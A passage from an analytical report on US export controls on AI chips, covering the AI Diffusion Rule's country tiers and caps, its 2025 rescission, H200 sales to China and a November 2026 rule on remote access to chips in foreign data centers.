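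BIS made some concessions to the critics. In the October 2023 equipment rule, it said it would consider, when reviewing license applications, whether a buyer could easily replace a controlled item, and it gave manufacturers in the United States and allied countries extra time to find new suppliers. Under the December 2024 rule for listed companies, BIS generally reviews an application case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job, in which case the buyer could turn to that product if BIS refused the sale.

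The critics also worried that the controls would push China to build its own industry faster. In 2022, Estevez said that was one reason BIS had cut off the components China needed to copy American tools. In January 2025, he said that China had been on that path long before the controls and that nothing BIS did was speeding it up. He cited intelligence that the public cannot check. He conceded that the controls "probably" confirmed to Chinese leaders that they were right to pursue self-reliance.

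### Would the rule strain alliances?

At the October 2022 event, Emily Kilcrease of CNAS objected that the rule was "very extraterritorial" and noted that earlier attempts to apply American law abroad had sometimes caused friction with allies instead of winning them over. Estevez replied that BIS had held detailed discussions with allied governments and companies about the chips and "didn't get friction." He thought some countries preferred the United States to be "the bad guy" because it gave them an excuse.

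He may well have been right, but that would have weakened his own bargain. A government that can let Washington take the blame has less reason to adopt a control itself and risk Chinese retaliation. It also gains little from the exemption if its companies have already accepted the American rule. This may help explain why allies with equipment makers adopted their own controls while no government formally joined the controls on chips.

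By January 2025, Estevez was more cautious about using the rule on allies. He called it "a great tool in our toolbox" but advised the incoming Trump administration against "just willy-nilly using" it. He said it might not be the best choice for dealing with a country that hosts American forces and could come under missile attack, "when you can negotiate an agreement with them." He didn't name a country, but Japan and South Korea both fit the description.

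He had already urged restraint at CNAS in 2022, and recalled using the word "willy-nilly" in earlier testimony to Congress. But while he ran BIS, it created four new versions of the rule for chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and expanded a fifth. In practice, he showed restraint mostly in whom BIS exempted.

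## Licensing by country: the AI Diffusion Rule, its rescission and the rule of November 2026

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended its license requirement for AI chips from selected groups of countries to the whole world. The rule's terms depended on where a buyer was located and headquartered. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) called it one of the administration's "most ambitious acts of economic and technological policymaking."

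BIS under Estevez defended the rule in its preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces in part. BIS wrote that advanced AI models could help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also expected the same models to bring large benefits, in areas such as healthcare and education, if "validated entities operating under secure conditions" held them. BIS therefore wanted some control over who could assemble large clusters of chips anywhere in the world, as well as to keep chips out of China.

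In October 2022, Estevez defended acting alone as a down payment that other governments would match. That argument does not fit the Diffusion Rule well, because BIS was now deciding how many chips companies in other countries could buy and was no longer mainly asking their governments to restrict their own exports.

### Three groups of countries

BIS measured chip orders in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The terms below come from the archived text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), and the H100 equivalents are calculated using an H100 TPP of about 15,800.

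| Group | Members | Terms for large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Most favored | 18 destinations, plus the United States | No license if the buyer was both located and headquartered in the group and signed a certificate |
| Middle | All countries not in the other two groups | A license, with approval presumed up to a national cap of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for 2025 to 2027, and denial above it |
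| Most restricted | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | A license, with denial presumed |

A government in the middle group could raise its cap by up to 100 percent by giving assurances to Washington. BIS's list of countries that had done so was empty when the rule came out, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that it was still empty in July 2025. A company could also apply to become a validated end user, which would let it receive chips for approved data centers without a license for each shipment.

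Buyers outside the most restricted group of countries could each receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS counted purchases against the ultimate parent company's allowance, so a buyer could not get more by ordering through several subsidiaries or suppliers.

An order of 10,000 H100s for a Polish company's data center in Warsaw would come to about 158 million TPP, nearly six times the small-order limit, so the seller would need a license. BIS would presumably grant it while Poland was under its cap, but the order would use up a fifth of the country's three-year allowance. A Taiwanese company ordering the same chips for Taipei would only have to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to send them outside the favored group without permission.

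BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who obtains them can run the model. Under the rule, a developer needed a license to send the unpublished weights of certain advanced models abroad. BIS would presumably refuse the license if the recipient was headquartered outside the favored group. It exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model, so the exemption would have grown as published models improved.

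Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, and data centers had until January 15, 2026, to meet some of the security standards. BIS said the delay would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. The delay also left the next administration to decide whether to enforce the rule.

### The favored countries and Wassenaar's members

The 18 favored destinations were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. All except Taiwan belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

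But most Wassenaar members were not on the list. Russia was in the most restricted group, and 23 others were in the middle one: Argentina, Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Mexico, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Africa, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine.

Wassenaar membership was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the best terms. Of the 18 countries that received them, 17 were members, but most rich allies of the United States joined Wassenaar decades ago, so almost any list of close allies would overlap with its membership. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), BIS chose the 18 for their safeguards against diversion (the resale of chips to forbidden buyers) and for the security interests they share with Washington. Many of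 the members left out are treaty allies with their own export control systems.

Six weeks earlier, BIS had cited membership in regimes such as Wassenaar when it exempted some countries from its new rule on chipmaking equipment. The two decisions are compatible because BIS was judging different things. For the equipment exemption, it had to judge whether a government could control what its companies sold, which Wassenaar members promise to do. Membership is much weaker evidence that a country could safely host large numbers of chips, which was what BIS had to judge for the Diffusion Rule.

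The favored list matches cooperation outside Wassenaar a little better. BIS favored France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Japan, which had all adopted national controls on quantum or semiconductor technology in 2024. But it also favored South Korea, which was not among the eleven countries that had matched the American controls of September 2024.

The list also divided the European Union, favoring ten member states over the other 17, although goods move freely among them. A company headquartered in Poland could not avoid the terms for Poland by building its data center in Germany, because the exemption depended on headquarters as well as location.

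### What BIS objected to in May 2025

When the Trump administration first said it would scrap the rule, BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule," according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS formally announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation," burdened companies with new requirements and undermined US diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

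Two of these three complaints were about harm to American companies and innovation. The third was about other governments, and it reads more as an objection to the ranking of countries than to the lack of allied consent. By then, industry and American partners and allies had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A government in the middle group could resent being ranked below its neighbors even if it had no interest in controlling chips itself.

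In these statements, BIS promised a simpler American rule rather than a negotiated one. It did not say that Washington should have sought agreement first, at Wassenaar or anywhere else. This is consistent with what Kessler told BIS staff in March, when he refused to spend 12 months in talks with allies. The rescission is therefore poor evidence of any wish to return to multilateral controls, since it rejected only one unilateral control.

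### Eighteen months on the books

The May 2025 announcement did not change the regulations. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) as a promise not to enforce the rule and a plan to rescind it. BIS had told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and said it would publish a formal notice of rescission, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), updated after the announcement.

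BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had said that the rule would rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and set up a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI technology.

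In the meantime, companies had to work out which parts of the Diffusion Rule BIS was not enforcing. Some provisions restated older requirements, such as the license needed for chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that its non-enforcement policy did not cover these chips, because that requirement predated the rule. The guidance let "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using chips they already had until further notice, but Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined the phrase.

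### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026, while the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations, the United States reopened a way for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions, the buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list remote users located in, or owned by companies from, China, Russia and six other places.

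Washington needed no other government's consent to tighten or loosen its policy, and a Wassenaar listing would not have changed this. But the decision to loosen it made it harder to ask allies to give up their own sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the month's developments, which included growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to chips, sent "mixed signals."

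CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that governments used to relax export controls only when an adversary changed its behavior or the risks changed, and never as a concession in negotiations. That may be too absolute for several decades of policy, but trust still matters, because an ally that adopts a control to match a US one takes the risk that the US will later relax its own.

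### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), ended the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. It also closed a gap in the older chip controls that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centers abroad when they could not import them.

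In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position but does not abandon it, because BIS attached the license requirement to the chips and not to the rental of their computing power.

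Suppose a German data center company orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company whose parent is in China. The rented chips total 15.8 million TPP, above the limit of 12 million (about 760 H100s). If the seller knows of the plan, the seller needs a license, which BIS will decide on case by case. If the German company makes the plan only after the chips arrive, it needs the license itself. BIS adds together data centers that operate as one, so spreading the work across them does not avoid the limit.

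BIS required data centers that already served such customers above the limit to obtain a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions." It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat.

This control applies in every country, so Germany's membership in Wassenaar makes no difference to the German company. A Wassenaar listing would have been a poor substitute, because even if members had agreed to require export licenses for the chips, a German official would have had no reason to review a sale inside Germany.

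The second part of the rule sets license requirements by destination. BIS restored them for the country groups it had covered before the Diffusion Rule and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." None of the five belongs to Wassenaar, but most other non-members are not on the list. The list includes Singapore even though Singapore has adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's.

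Companies headquartered in the United States do not need a license for chips they use in the five countries, as long as the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A German cloud company building in Malaysia does not get this exemption. The exemption fits the May 2025 complaint about burdens on American business. The rule fits the diplomatic complaint less well, because BIS was again ranking countries, though it singled out far fewer for new restrictions than the Diffusion Rule had.

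BIS also tightened its checks on chip factories and packaging companies. These companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips unless they can show otherwise, and the new rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a country that faces a license requirement.

The Commerce Department said it would consider responding to governments that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export control system. It could also put foreign companies and individuals involved in the evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. BIS's September and December 2024 rules had offered exemptions to countries that adopted equivalent controls. This time BIS relied more on threats, none of which it had yet carried out.

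The administration called the Diffusion Rule bad for diplomatic relations, but BIS kept parts of it, as Morrison Foerster notes. It kept a license exception for private companies that develop, make or store advanced chips for customers outside the most restricted group. It also kept a wider version of the foreign direct product rule, its broadest claim over other countries' trade. BIS had claimed authority over foreign-made AI chips only when they were going to particular destinations, and the Diffusion Rule extended that authority to chips going anywhere. A chip going from Taiwan to France may need no license, but it is still subject to American regulations.

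### Who wrote it, and what Kessler thinks

It is unclear how much the November rule reveals about export control officials' views. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the President's staff for security policy) wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule and the press release use "super intelligence," or "SI," instead of BIS's earlier term, "artificial intelligence." An executive order required the change, which does not affect which chips the rule covers.

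The threats against countries that tolerate evasion resemble the approach Kessler described to his staff in March 2025, when he said Washington would decide what it wanted from allies and "go and get it." But if other parts of the government wrote the rule, it is not evidence of his views. His clearest known statements are still those he made to the Senate and to his staff in early 2025. No view of Wassenaar or allied controls was found in his later testimony, including that of July 14, 2026, which does not show whether he had changed his mind.
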